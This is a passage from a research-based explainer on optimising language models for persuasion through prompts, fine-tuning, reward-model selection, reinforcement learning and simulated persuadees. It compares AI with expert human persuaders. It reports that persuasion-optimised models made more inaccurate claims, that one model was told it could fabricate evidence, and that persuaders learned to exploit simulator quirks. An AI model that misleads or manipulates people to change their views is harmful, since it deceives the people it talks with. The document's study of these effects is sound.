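In each conversation, the software gave the model one of eight instructions at random. The plain instruction, to be as persuasive as possible, moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points (pp). An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 pp, which is 27% more. Letting the model mix strategies freely beat the plain instruction by 1.4 pp, and arguing like a professional debater beat it by 1.3 pp. Two strategies with a good reputation among campaigners were less effective than the plain instruction: appealing to the person's own moral values, by 0.8 pp, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views,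 by 1.5 pp.

An operator can act on such results by changing a paragraph of the model's instructions. This works even with a closed model, and anyone who reads the new instructions can see what the system has learned.

The lesson may not hold for a different model, though. In the first round of conversations, with 13 models of very different sizes, debating did slightly better than facts. In the third experiment, which used only the leading commercial models of the time, deep canvassing fell to 3.5 percentage points below the plain instruction. Instructions also cover only what somebody has noticed and can put into words.

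### Fine-tuning on conversations that worked

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples. It adjusts the model's weights, θ, to reduce a quantity called the loss:

L(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here x is the conversation so far, y_t is the next word of the example reply, y_<t is the part of the reply before that word, and π_θ is the probability the model gives to that word. A word the model gave a 10% chance adds 2.3 to the loss, and a word it gave a 50% chance adds 0.7. As the loss falls, the model becomes more likely to write the example reply.

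Nothing in the formula refers to persuasion, so the model learns what works only from the choice of examples. Hackenburg and colleagues chose conversations by how far the person's final rating exceeded a prediction, because choosing the highest final ratings would mostly have picked people who had agreed from the start. The prediction was based on the person's first rating, the issue, their age, their politics and several other characteristics. After discarding conversations held by the six weakest models, they kept the quarter that exceeded the prediction by the most. This gave them 9,270 conversations for training and 1,032 for checking the result.

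They used these to train two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and the much larger Llama-3.1-405B. The persuasive effect rose by 0.26 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

The method for choosing examples may explain the disappointing result. The study's standard errors imply that, after allowing for people's first ratings, their final ratings still had a standard deviation of about 15 points. Suppose differences in conversation quality account for a standard deviation of 2 points within that. Final ratings in the top quarter of conversations would then exceed the prediction from first ratings by about 19 points on average. But quality would account for only 4/225 of the variance, or 1.8%, so a model that copied those conversations perfectly would gain only about 0.3 points. The rest of the 19 points would come from people who were more open to persuasion that day or who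 moved the slider a little further.

Imitating successful conversations also makes no use of the failed ones. If the system gives people the same compliment in 80% of successful conversations and 80% of unsuccessful ones, the compliment makes no difference, but a model trained only on the successes will learn to give it.

The only clear effect of fine-tuning was to raise the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points. Many of the training examples came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the Llama models may have picked up some of its tendencies.

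### Reward models and best-of-k selection

A reward model predicts how a conversation will turn out from what has been said so far. It learns from conversations that failed as well as those that worked. Hackenburg and colleagues built theirs by training GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, about as many as the imaginary charity holds in six days.

They made partial copies of each conversation (the first turn, the first two turns, and so on) and trained the model to predict the final change of opinion from each. At seven turns per conversation, that makes nearly 400,000 examples, although there are still only 56,283 outcomes. They also trained the model to predict the person's next message, whether the person would give the latest reply a thumbs-up, and how they would rate the conversation on qualities such as enjoyment and empathy. The researchers didn't need these extra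 predictions themselves, but learning to make them helped keep the model from memorising individual conversations.

Each time the participant sent a message, the persuading model wrote 12 possible replies in the second experiment and 20 in the third. The reward model scored them, and the software sent the one with the highest score. The persuading model's weights stayed the same throughout.

| Persuading model | Persuasive effect without selection (pp) | With selection (pp) | Gain (pp) |
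|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.93 | 8.97 | 3.04 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 7.64 | 9.76 | 2.12 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.62 | 8.89 | 0.27 |
| Grok-3 | 9.05 | 9.66 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.51 | 11.78 | 1.27 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 11.76 | 12.74 | 0.98 |

The Llama results in the table come from the second experiment and the rest from the third. Across the two Llama models, with and without fine-tuning, selection added 2.32 pp (95% interval 1.89 to 2.75). Llama-3.1-8B is small enough to run on a laptop, and with selection it did at least as well as GPT-4o did without selection in the same experiment.

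The commercial models gained much less. Selection added an average of 0.80 percentage points in the third experiment and nothing measurable in the second, for a combined estimate of 0.63 percentage points.

### How much choosing among replies can add

A short calculation shows where these gains come from. At any given point in a conversation, a model could write many replies, some more helpful than others. Let σ be the standard deviation of the replies' true effects on the outcome, and let ρ be the correlation between those effects and the reward model's scores. If the effects and scores are both normally distributed, a reply that scores z standard deviations above the mean has an expected true effect ρσz above the mean.

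The highest of k scores lies E(k) standard deviations above the mean, where E(k) is 0.56 for 2 replies, 1.63 for 12, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. Sending the top scorer therefore gains about

ρσE(k)

The same E(k) accounts for the false winners among the charity's 20 equally good strategies, whose scores were pure noise. When the scores are perfect, ρ is 1 and the whole advantage is real.

A reward model with ρ = 0.2 would be poor, since its scores would explain only 4% of the variation between replies. If σ = 1 pp, the reply it scores highest out of 12 would still be better than average by 0.2 × 1 × 1.63 = 0.33 pp. If the gains at each turn add up, seven turns bring 2.3 pp, about what Hackenburg and colleagues measured on the Llama models. Other values of ρ and σ would fit equally well, but the example shows how a weak predictor can produce a useful gain when it is used to choose the reply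 at every turn.

Writing more replies soon stops being worthwhile. Going from 12 to 20 replies raises E(k) by 15%, and going from 12 to 100 raises it by 54% but requires more than eight times as much writing.

The commercial models had 20 candidates in the third experiment, so with the same ρ and σ they should have gained more than the Llama models did, but they gained only about a third as much. Dividing each gain by E(k) shows that ρσ was only about 30% as large for the commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that this is because the commercial models' replies varied less in persuasiveness. Developers train their leading models to answer consistently, and if all 20 replies make the same argument in slightly different words, choosing the best one adds little, however good the reward model is.

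Uniform replies are a more likely explanation than a less accurate reward model, at least for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had the smallest gain in the table. A reward model could be less accurate if, for example, it had not been trained on conversations by the model whose replies it was scoring, but a large share of the conversations in this one's training data came from that version of GPT-4o.

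An operator could make the candidate replies more varied. In these experiments, all the candidates at a given turn followed the same instruction, so the reward model never compared, say, a statistic with a story. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore regard their gains as a lower bound. All the models in the table are at least a year and a half old, and how much selection adds now depends on how varied current models' replies are.

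### What the selection favoured

Although nobody designed the reward model to prefer facts, the Llama models made 1.15 more fact-checkable claims per conversation when it chose their replies. This fits a wider pattern in the levers study. Across the eight instructions, those that produced more claims were also more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.77 (though the interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99), and each extra claim was associated with a further 0.30 pp of persuasion. Across all the conditions in the three experiments, information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

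The number of claims explains less of the reward model's effect. At 0.30 pp per claim, the 1.15 extra claims would account for about 0.35 pp of the 2.32 pp that selection added. The rate comes from comparing instructions and may not apply exactly to replies chosen one at a time, but most of the gain probably came from something else about the replies, such as their relevance, order or tone.

The researchers also used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims from the conversations, and a version of it with web search to score each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. To test this method, two professional fact-checkers rated the accuracy of 198 of the messages, and their scores correlated with the automated ones at 0.84. The researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate, and 81% did.

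Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

- Best-of-k selection lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 pp on the Llama models. It made no clear difference on the commercial ones, where it had also added less persuasion.
- With the instruction to use facts and evidence, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.
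- That version was 3.5 pp more persuasive than the one from August 2024, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 pp lower. The two are about the same size and differ in the training OpenAI gave them afterwards. For comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training adds 1.6 pp of persuasion.

The researchers looked for the most persuasive combination of model, instruction, training and personal information. They used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations it expected to be most persuasive. Each prediction came from data that excluded the conversation in question, which guards against selecting conversations that did well by chance. The selected conversations moved opinion by 15.9 percentage points, compared with 9.4 points for the average conversation. Among people who had disagreed at the start,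 the effect was 26.1 points.

The 500 conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims each, compared with 5.6 in the average conversation, and 30.0% of the claims were inaccurate (29.7% in the July 2025 preprint), compared with 16.0%. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one. Models have since come to make far more claims, with 37 per conversation in the comparison with canvassers.

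### Whether false claims persuade better

These results have two possible explanations. False claims might be more persuasive than true ones, in which case training for persuasion teaches a model to mislead. Or the falsehoods might be a by-product of making so many claims. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model that keeps adding claims may eventually run out of facts it can state reliably and start using less reliable ones.

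Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling Llama-3.1-405B that it could make up evidence whenever this would be more persuasive than the truth. Compared with the ordinary instruction to use facts, this raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points. The persuasive effect was 0.7 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all the study's conditions, they also found that making more inaccurate claims didn't make a model more persuasive when the total number of claims was held constant.

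Both results favour the by-product explanation, but the experiment tested only a small increase in false claims, so it provides little evidence about a system that lies often and well. Models following the fact-based instruction made about nine claims per conversation in that part of the study. If this model did too, 2.5 pp amounts to one extra false claim in every four or five conversations, which probably wouldn't have changed much.

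If the by-product explanation is right, an operator could in principle also train a model for accuracy while losing little persuasiveness. The reward model here learned only from changes of opinion.

### Personal information

Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information about the person being persuaded in three ways. In the first experiment, they added the person's initial rating and stated reasons for it to the instructions. Later they also used details such as age, education and party, and included them in the data for fine-tuning and for the reward model. On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to an effect of 8.5 percentage points, and no version added more than 1 percentage point.

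This is much less than public worry about "microtargeting" suggests. Hackenburg and colleagues take it as evidence that different people mostly respond to the same arguments. Another possible reason is that the person being persuaded soon says what bothers them, so a model without a profile gets some of the same information a few minutes into the conversation.

The small effect may help explain why earlier studies disagreed about personalisation. With 15 points of variation between people, detecting a difference of 0.43 pp takes about 19,000 conversations with personalisation and as many without. A study of a few hundred people could, by chance, have found a much larger effect or one in the opposite direction.

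### What was left after a month

In the first experiment, the researchers contacted people again a month later and found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. In the first round of conversations, for example, the effect had fallen from 8.8 to 3.2 percentage points.

Some participants instead read a 200-word message by the same model. The message moved opinion by 6.1 percentage points at first and by 3.0 points a month later. The conversation's effect was therefore almost 3 points larger on the day and almost no larger after a month, although the later difference could be off by nearly 2 points either way.

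This matters for training because the reward model learned from ratings that people gave within minutes of the conversation, so it may have learned to reward changes of mind that fade. The follow-up took place before the researchers trained anything, so it can't show how much of the 2.32 pp from selection would have lasted. An operator who wanted lasting change could train on the later ratings, but would have to wait a month for each round of data and would have no data from people who didn't reply.

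### Reinforcement learning

With best-of-12 selection, the model writes twelve replies for every one it sends. Reinforcement learning does the extra computation during training instead. The model holds conversations and receives a reward for each, and the training makes replies that led to high rewards more likely. Afterwards, the model needs to write only one reply per turn.

The usual objective is to choose the weights θ that maximise

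J(θ) = E[R] − β × KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

E[R] is the average reward over the model's conversations. The second term penalises drift from the original model, π_ref. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over the new model's replies, and β sets the weight of the penalty. If training has made a reply ten times as likely, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β at 0.05 the penalty is about 0.12. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), which trains a small model to persuade simulated people, sets β to 0.05.

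For a single reply y, the policy that maximises this objective has a simple form:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

Training multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that grows with that reply's reward. If one reply's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, training multiplies its odds against the other by about 7.4 when β is 0.05, but by only about 1.2 when β is 0.5.

Without the penalty for diverging from the original model, the model could write anything that scored well. The reward often comes from a reward model trained on conversations that resemble the original model's. For replies very different from those, its predictions are unreliable, and some will be much too high. Reinforcement learning tends to find these replies because it searches for high scores, whether or not they are accurate. Best-of-k selection is safer in this respect because it can send only replies that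 the original model has written. Its divergence from that model is at most ln k − (k − 1)/k, or about 1.6 for 12 replies.

### Learning from pairs of replies

Preference optimisation is a shortcut that needs neither a reward model nor new conversations. It takes two arguments for the same claim, one of which changed more minds than the other, and trains the model to favour the winner. Let h be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the winner against the loser, compared with the original model. One version, Identity Preference Optimization, minimises

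(h − 1/(2τ))²

When τ is 0.5, the target for h is 1, so training pushes the winner's odds towards about 2.7 times their original value and no further. This limits drift in much the same way as the penalty in reinforcement learning.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B using a set of arguments that the AI company Anthropic had published in 2024, with readers' opinions before and after reading each one. They first fine-tuned the model to imitate the arguments, then added preference optimisation on pairs in which one argument had clearly moved readers more than the other. To measure the results, they had 835 new participants read texts on ten American issues, such as whether to abolish the penny.

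Fine-tuning raised the change in opinion by 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimisation, the only stage that used the readers' ratings, added 0.03, an effect indistinguishable from zero. With about 175 people in each group, the true effect could be between roughly −0.2 and 0.2, so the experiment may have missed a modest benefit. The preference pairs also came from the same arguments that the model had already learned to imitate, so it may have had little left to learn from them.

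Fine-tuning did almost nothing in the levers study, but the starting points were very different. Dalmiere and colleagues compared their fine-tuned model with one they had trained on conspiracy websites, which left more room for improvement from imitating competent arguments. They also tested written texts rather than conversations. In their experiment, texts by GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text, even though the model had information about each reader, whereas a single message by GPT-4o had moved British participants by about 6 percentage points. The gain from training evidently depends a good deal on the set-up.

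### Which turn deserves the credit

Reinforcement learning on whole conversations has the same trouble assigning credit as a bandit that picks a move at each turn. Suppose a woman gives £10 after seven turns with the charity's system. Perhaps the third reply convinced her, and the fifth, which dodged a question about overheads, nearly put her off. The simplest form of reinforcement learning applies the final reward to every turn, so the evasive reply becomes more likely along with the convincing one.

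The errors cancel out over enough conversations, because evasive answers turn up more often in those that fail, but this takes a great many conversations. Suppose one way of answering an objection adds 1 point to people's final ratings, which vary by 15 points for other reasons. By the formula for comparing two strategies, the system needs about 3,500 conversations with that answer and 3,500 without it to detect the difference reliably. The system also has to learn about thousands of such choices.

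A reward model can speed this up if it predicts the outcome from a partial conversation. The credit for each turn is the prediction after it minus the prediction before it. Suppose the predicted chance of a donation is 9% at the start, 14% after the system explains what £10 buys, 8% after the evasive answer and 17% after a proper one. The credits for the three replies are +5, −6 and +9 percentage points. Training then makes the evasive reply less likely even if the woman goes on to give. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model had learned from partial conversations, so it could have supplied such figures, but they used it only to choose replies. Any error in the predictions becomes an error in the credit.

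*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* takes a similar approach, combining a reward for the final outcome with a half-weighted score for progress along the way. Its training method runs several conversations from the same starting point and rewards each relative to the others. Because the persuadee is the same every time, differences in outcome depend more on the replies. This works when software plays the persuadee, but not with a real person, who can't hear the same appeal for the first time more than once.

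## Practising on simulated people

Reinforcement learning needs thousands of practice conversations, and the model persuades poorly in the early ones. Holding these conversations with people is slow and expensive. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) reports paying people $15 an hour plus bonuses to act as persuaders and persuadees. The plan was to run 100 trials in each condition, but dropouts and trouble pairing people up reduced that to between 35 and 62. At that wage, a million conversations of nine minutes, the average length in the levers study, would cost $2.25 million and take 150,000 hours of people's time. Experiments on people also require their consent, and a half-trained model may tell them something harmful.

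Developers often train persuasion policies on simulated persuadees, which are language models playing the person to be persuaded. A simulated persuadee answers within seconds, and the developer can restart it as often as needed. But this training makes a policy better at persuading a language model, which helps the operator only if people respond in much the same way.

### Three simulated audiences

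Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained one small model to change another's stance on controversial claims. Llama-3.1-8B played the persuadee and gave its stance on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The persuader, the even smaller Llama-3.2-3B, received a reward equal to the change in that stance. After reinforcement learning on about 2,700 examples, its average effect over three rounds rose from 0.21 points to 0.38. Cheng and You then tried the trained persuader on two models that it had not practised on:

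| Simulated persuadee | Average change before training (points) | After training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 |

The choice of persuadee made more difference than the training. Even before training, the persuader moved Mistral six times as far as it moved Llama, and the results don't show which of the two is more like a person. Cheng and You recruited 45 people to read transcripts and judge whether the simulated persuadee's changes of mind were reasonable, but nobody tried to persuade the recruits themselves.

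*Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (2024) describes a system that appeals for charity donations. It learned from old dialogues that a language model had partly rewritten to show how they could have gone better. When a donor was sceptical of charities, the system responded to the doubts, while a version trained without the rewritten dialogues kept telling sad stories.

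Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, had the model Mistral-7B play the donor. At each turn, their policy estimated the donor's personality from the latest exchange and chose one of 27 strategies, such as praising the donor or stressing the charity's credibility. The training method estimated how much reward each strategy would eventually bring from that point in the conversation. The reward was

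0.4 × agreement + 0.4 × donation − 0.2 × change of mind

where the last term penalised donors' going back on what they had said.

A simulated donor has no money to give, so three small models predicted the outcomes from the text of the conversation. Their predictions explained 15.5% of the variation in donations, 6.3% of the variation in changes of mind and 1.5% of the variation in agreement, the last of which was indistinguishable from zero. A weak predictor can still improve a policy, as the reward model in the levers study did, but Zeng and colleagues also used these predictors to grade the policies. Policies with personality estimates generally earned higher predicted rewards, but the researchers did not test any policy on human donors, so it is unclear whether the estimates would bring in more money.

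*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* uses a persuadee that is harder to win over. Qwen3-14B plays the role, with a hidden reason for resisting: a firm belief, a threat to the person's identity, a dislike of pressure, or mixed feelings. Under its instructions, pushy language should increase resistance, and a strategy used more than twice without progress should permanently stop working. The software doesn't keep a running total of the pressure, so these effects occur only if the model infers the pressure from the conversation and responds as instructed.

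The persuader was a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. In 120 new scenarios, training raised the share of conversations that ended in full agreement from 5.0% to 52.5%. The share was 35.8% with training that rewarded only the end of the conversation, and 25.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model without this training. This study didn't test its persuader on people either.

### One training episode

To reward each turn, the software in *Implicit Beliefs* questions the simulated persuadee behind the scenes. After each reply, it makes a copy of the conversation, asks the model three yes-or-no questions there, and deletes the copy. The questions are whether the persuader understands the persuadee's worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether the persuadee has become more open to the proposal. The score for each is the model's probability of answering yes minus its probability of answering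 no, so it runs from −1 to 1. If B_t is the average of the three scores after turn t, the reward for that turn is

r_t = (B_t − B_(t−1)) / 2

In one scenario, a lab manager has to persuade the head of the lab to register a study plan in advance and repeat an experiment before submitting a major paper. The head of the lab resists pressure however good the arguments are. The trained persuader's conversation went like this:

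| Turn | Persuader's move | Understands | Persuasive | More open | Reward | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks what lies behind the concern | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.000 | 1.57 |
| 2 | Presents the plan as a matter of credibility | −0.98 | −1.00 | −0.96 | 0.010 | 1.62 |
| 3 | Offers a specific 30-day plan | 0.99 | −0.64 | 1.00 | 0.716 | 1.67 |
| 4 | Hands the decision back | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.242 | 1.36 |
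| 5 | Calls it a shared choice, and the persuadee accepts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.032 | 1.29 |

This conversation comes from a test, but it can show how training would work. The credit column depends on a few invented figures, which appear in these steps:

1. The software scores the outcome: 3 for full acceptance, 1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection. Another model rates the persuader's strategy from 1 to 5, and the software adds that rating minus 3. With a rating of 4, this conversation scores 3 + 1 = 4.
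2. The software runs three more conversations from the same starting point. Suppose they score 1, −1 and −2. The four scores have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2.65, so the successful conversation gets an outcome credit of (4 − 0.5)/2.65 = 1.32.
3. Each turn also gets credit for progress from that turn onwards. The software halves the turn rewards and subtracts the average across all four conversations, say 0.05. For turn 3 this gives 0.308 + 0.071 − 0.034 = 0.345, which brings its total credit to 1.67.
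4. The software updates the persuader's weights using these credits, so the offer of a 30-day plan gets the biggest push.

Each update uses 64 conversations across 16 scenarios. The persuader performed best after 60 updates, or 3,840 conversations, which is less than half a day's traffic for the imaginary charity.

Most of the credit in this example comes from the outcome. The progress scores matter most when all four conversations have the same outcome score, because the outcome credit is then zero. When the researchers trained on outcomes alone, this happened in 21% of groups, and the persuader learned nothing from those groups.

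### Do people respond as the models do?

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared how models and people responded to the same arguments. The arguments came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite challenges and publicly mark the replies that changed their mind. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's mind and one that hadn't. Eight models then played the poster and judged every reply separately.

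The best model, GPT-5.5, was right 58.9% of the time and the worst, GPT-4o-mini, 53.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this error is unavoidable, because nobody can predict a stranger's reaction perfectly, but the models also differed from people in systematic ways. Material that went beyond the original post made a reply more persuasive to people and less persuasive to models. Purely emotional replies persuaded 42% of the people and 24% of the models, although there were only about 60 such replies. Replies that combined other appeals with expertise or personal experience worked better on models than on people.

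A policy that practised on these models might therefore learn to stay close to what the person has already said and to stress its credentials. Stressing credentials could be a mistake. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found that people changed their views less when the persuader relied more on authority, both in their own 32 conversations and in 750 from an earlier study. The relationship was only just statistically significant, and the persuaders' reliance on authority was not randomised.

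The models also agreed with one another much more than with people. This weakens the common check of trying a persuader on a model it hasn't practised on. The persuader from *Implicit Beliefs* had practised on neither GPT-5.6 Luna nor Claude Haiku 4.5, yet it won full agreement in 75% of its conversations with the first and 45% of those with the second. So it had learned more than the peculiarities of Qwen3-14B, but it may have learned peculiarities that all three models share.

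The wording of the role can change how easily a simulated persuadee is convinced. When Chen and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite play the poster, 37.6% of its judgements were false acceptances, in which it wrongly judged that an unsuccessful reply had changed the poster's mind. When they asked it to predict the poster's reaction as an observer, false acceptances fell to 8.6%, but false rejections rose from 8.0% to 38.2%. A developer's choice of wording could therefore determine whether a system trains on a persuadee that is too easy or too hard to convince.

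### Learning the simulator's quirks

Moore and colleagues compared the persuasiveness of five leading models with that of a simple program that repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false" at every turn, followed by the proposition. The program ranked second of the six when an ordinary language model played the persuadee, and first when the researchers also gave that model a map of related beliefs. In one conversation about government censorship of the internet, the program moved the persuadee's belief by 89 percentage points, while GPT-5's arguments moved it by 0.3. Reinforcement learning against such a persuadee could train a model to mostly repeat itself.

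Simulated people are also too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same customer-service-style tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration, so AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports that simulators struggle to keep to the goals and profiles developers assign them. They can also slip out of their roles. In an example conversation from Zeng and colleagues, the persuader asks the simulated donor how much it would like to give. The donor replies as if it were the fundraiser, asking whether $2 would feel comfortable and describing the food that $2 could buy.

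A policy can also learn the rules its developers wrote into the simulation. In *Implicit Beliefs*, the persuadee's instructions tell it to end the conversation if the last two turns brought nothing new. The persuader's instructions tell it to switch arguments within one or two turns of meeting resistance. The paper acknowledges that success therefore partly measures how well a persuader follows this advice.

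When the researchers doubled the weight of the turn rewards, the persuader moved the persuadee's belief just as far but won full agreement in only 30.0% of conversations, down from 52.5%. It had an incentive to ask questions that made the persuadee feel understood, but spelling out who would do what, and when, was better at securing agreement. The double-weight version had the highest acceptance rate during training and the lowest on new scenarios, so a developer who looked only at the training results would have chosen the wrong version.

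The best evidence on how well training with simulated users carries over to real people comes from ordinary AI assistants rather than persuaders. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of the same assistant with different simulated users. Training with a model that had only been told to act like a user raised the assistant's score with that simulated user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. Almost none of this improvement carried over to a study with 283 people, who preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time.

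### What human data can correct

Suh and colleagues got better results by fine-tuning the simulated user on messages that real users had sent to chatbots. People preferred the assistant trained with this simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time. Benchmark tests suggested that a larger fine-tuned simulator would help further, while a larger role-playing model brought no clear benefit. But the fine-tuning used a very large collection of conversations, and few operators have that many records of people changing their minds.

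Building some psychology into the simulator may reduce how much data it needs. Moore and colleagues linked each proposition to a few related beliefs, so that a persuadee who comes to think short videos harm attention also becomes more likely to think social media make people stupid. Software splits each message into claims and uses a fixed rule to update the beliefs they concern. Against this persuadee, the program that repeated one sentence came last of the six.

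A language model rated this persuadee's conversations 81 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80 for real people's and 65 for the ordinary simulator's. Responding like a particular person is harder than sounding human, and the two simulators did about equally well at it. When Moore and colleagues compared simulated and real people who had started with similar beliefs, the new simulator's average error was 0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ordinary one's was 0.145. In *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025), three annotators tried to tell simulated users from real ones. They labelled 48% of conversations human and 32% simulated, and couldn't decide about the other 20%. This also tests how the conversations read, and is little evidence of whether the same arguments would work on simulated and real users.

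Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, instead gave models a formula for weighing evidence. Their game uses trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The prosecution reveals evidence over three rounds, and a model playing the court updates its belief that the defendant is guilty. One of the formulas, Grether's model, is

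odds of guilt afterwards = (odds before)^α × (strength of evidence)^β

where the strength of the evidence is how many times more likely it would be if the defendant were guilty than if they were innocent. A perfectly rational court has α = β = 1. If it starts with a 25% belief in guilt, the odds are 1 to 3, and evidence with a strength of 4 raises the belief to 57%. A court that underreacts to evidence, with β = 0.5, reaches only 40%. One that overreacts, with β = 1.5, reaches 73%.

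Large models could follow such formulas from instructions alone. Small ones needed reinforcement learning, which cut the gap between their stated beliefs and the formula's answers by an average of 26.5%. This measures how well the models follow the formula, not how closely they resemble people. To compare the models with people, the researchers used real verdicts from 56,623 cases to estimate α and β for each of 446 court sessions. Stronger models given these values matched the verdicts better than models given only a persona description, by roughly 4.7% to 9.1%.

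Persuaders trained on a mixture of rational and biased courts changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than those trained only on rational courts, even when GPT-5-mini was the target. Training on varied listeners seems to make a policy less dependent on one kind of listener, but the listeners in this test were also models.

An operator with only a small human sample can at least correct the simulator's average. If simulated people move 15 points on average on a 100-point scale, and 500 real people who hear the same policy move 9, the operator can subtract 6 points from the simulated results. If the real people's responses have a standard deviation of 15 points, their average is accurate to within about 1.3 points.

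Those 500 people are too few to correct the simulator's ranking of strategies. If half of them hear facts and half hear a story, the operator can reliably detect only a difference of about 3.8 points or more, but the strategies in the levers study often differed by just one or two points. A simulator that ranks the wrong strategy first could easily pass this check.

If the simulator predicted individual responses well, its predictions could reduce the number of human participants needed, as ratings taken before a conversation do. But the best model's predictions in Chen and colleagues' test correlated with people's responses at about 0.18, which would reduce the sample by only 3%.

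Corrections also go out of date, because the 500 people heard messages from the policy as it was that day, and further training moves it towards messages that none of them heard. Suh and colleagues suggest retraining the simulator as the policy changes, or branching short simulated exchanges off real conversations to leave less time for drift. Either approach needs a continuing supply of human data.

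The simulations omit some effects. Moore and colleagues' persuadee, for example, has no model of trust built up over a relationship. A simulated donor gives up nothing when it agrees to donate, and its conversation ends before it could have second thoughts. An operator has to follow up with real people to learn whether they actually donate, or still hold their new opinion a month later.

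## How this differs from persuasion by one person

A canvasser also learns from practice, sometimes faster than software does. One puzzled look can show that an argument was too complicated. But a canvasser can't detect a small difference in how well two good strategies work, because it appears only in the average of thousands of conversations.

### How long a lesson takes

By the sample-size formula, detecting a 1-point difference between two strategies on a 100-point attitude scale takes 19,600 conversations. That is nearly twice the typical career total of the professional canvassers whom Hackenburg and colleagues recruited. A person who holds 30 conversations a day would need about 650 working days to complete the test, while a system that holds 100,000 a day would need less than five hours.

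The system's speed advantage shrinks when outcomes arrive late. If the operator measures opinion a month after each conversation, the person finishes in about 680 days and the system in about 30. The system is then about 23 times as fast, instead of more than 3,000 times.

A person would also find the test hard to run, while software can pick a strategy at random every time. The canvasser would have to toss a coin before each conversation, keep to the chosen strategy even when the other seemed to suit the listener better, and write down every result. If they told stories only to people who looked receptive, they couldn't separate the effect of the story from the effect of the audience.

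Software also keeps a record that other people can copy and use, whereas nobody can copy a canvasser's memory of 10,000 conversations. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't let Hackenburg and colleagues share most of their transcripts, partly because the transcripts often contain personal data and partly because transcripts labelled with outcomes could help someone train a persuasion model.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

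None of this shows that AI persuades better than a skilled person. Hackenburg and colleagues tested that directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026, revised November). The paper reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. The 295 human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters, and canvassers.

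The researchers tried to give the experts a good chance. Experts could choose their issues and research them in advance, and the best could win £1,000 bonuses. Each debater held about five practice conversations. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week ahead.

In the first three experiments, persuadees rated one of ten British policy positions, exchanged text messages with a persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell persuadees whether they were talking to a person or to one of several leading AI models.

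AI was 4.6 percentage points more persuasive than the elite debaters (6.0 points in an analysis of the debaters' own experiment) and 5.9 points more persuasive than the canvassers. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with humans, depending on the group. The highest estimate for any individual human was 9.9 points, for a debater who had received coaching, compared with 13.9 points for AI.

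Despite their long experience, the canvassers were roughly as far behind AI as the debaters were. Because canvassers normally raise money, the fourth experiment tested them on fundraising. Their firm had collected £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023, an average of about £36.50 each. AI still raised giving by more than three times as much as the canvassers did. It persuaded more people to give (by 6.0 percentage points) and drew larger gifts from those who gave. However, at most £1 was at stake in the experiment, far less than the firm's donors typically gave.

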